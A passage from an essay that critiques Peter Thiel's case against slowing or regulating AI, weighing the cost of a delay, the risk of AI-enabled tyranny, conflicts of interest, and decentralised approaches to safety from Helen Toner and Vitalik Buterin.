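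Thiel's argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. On his own rough figure, AI adds one percentage point to growth each year for about ten years, leaving output 10% higher. A permanent ban would cost that 10% every year afterwards. A one-year delay would cost about 1% of output in each of ten years, or a tenth of a year's output in total. If a catastrophe would wipe out 30 years of output, the delay would make up for its cost by cutting the chance of that catastrophe by a third of a percentage point (0.1 ÷ 30), even before counting any lives. Nobody knows whether a year of extra safety work would do that much, and a delay by only the most careful developers might increase the risk. But anyone arguing that a delay is too expensive has to compare the cost of the delay, not of a permanent ban, with the reduction in risk.

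Thiel himself concedes that slow progress may have saved the world from blowing itself up, which is another reason to doubt that slowing down must do more harm than it prevents.

### How AI could produce the tyranny Thiel fears

Thiel treats AI and world government as rival dangers, but advanced AI could make a tyranny easier to establish. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, the writer Leighton Woodhouse points to the happier of the two endings in *AI 2027*, in which developers keep control of superintelligent AI and everyone becomes rich, but democracy has probably given way to autocracy. Woodhouse asks whose orders an army of AI soldiers would obey, which would depend on rules written by someone at an AI company.

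Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed within days. Machines might not refuse such an order. A world state would also need cheap surveillance, and even Bostrom's system of tags would depend on AI.

A country that won the AI race by a wide margin might be able to dominate the others without any treaty. Joe Lonsdale comes close to this worry in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He co-founded Palantir with Thiel and shares his dislike of "safetyism", the belief that safety justifies almost any control. But he reports Thiel's view that the power holding back the Antichrist can turn into it, and that this could happen to the United States if it became a uniform world order. Thiel's advice to accelerate as hard as possible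 doesn't address the possibility that racing ahead produces a world government instead of preventing one.

Regulation can still be dangerous, because a government that alone decides who may use powerful AI could become tyrannical. The risk of tyranny depends on how many people control the technology and who can check them, and a rule may spread that control or concentrate it. Requiring companies to report incidents lets outsiders see what they are doing, whereas creating a single state-run laboratory would give its directors enormous power.

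### Whose interests does the argument serve?

Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. Light regulation of AI and surveillance would probably make him richer.

That is a reason to check his facts carefully, especially those only he can supply, but it doesn't show that a world government would be harmless or that AI regulation can't lead to one. His interest in the current laws is also less direct than it looks. They apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, while Palantir mainly builds software around other companies' models. Strict privacy laws would hurt Palantir more.

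Thiel makes the same mistake about his opponents. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a book-length teaching on protecting human beings in the age of AI. According to Tuddenham, Thiel told his Nashville audience that the pope had needed a popular cause to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. Even if that were true, the pope's warnings could still be right. The company heads who favour a slowdown have interests too, since rules that a rich company can afford to follow may keep out poorer rivals.

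Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that Thiel's religious language closes the debate. People who disagree about a carbon tax or an AI audit can compare costs and suggest changes to its design, but they have much less to discuss once one side has called the other the Antichrist's foot soldiers.

### Safety without central control

Some people who take AI's dangers seriously share Thiel's distrust of central power. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a secular case for that distrust in *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* (2025). She borrows the word "dynamist" from the writer Virginia Postrel, who uses it for people who trust open-ended experiment and dislike attempts to plan the future from above. Toner believes advanced AI could be catastrophic, but she criticises safety proposals that would leave a few people in charge of it. By her standard, the state laws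 look fairly good, because published frameworks and audits give outsiders information without deciding who may build AI, while a licence that only three companies could get would look much worse.

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, so Bostrom's case for prevention is harder to answer when the danger is losing control of a superintelligence.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum with the help of a fellowship from Thiel's foundation, offers a partial answer in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He put the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 10%, and also feared a world in which one organisation controls AI. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software. An air filter protects people from an engineered virus whoever made it, and using one doesn't require a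 world government. It is much harder to identify a similar defence against an AI that is better than people at getting round their defences.
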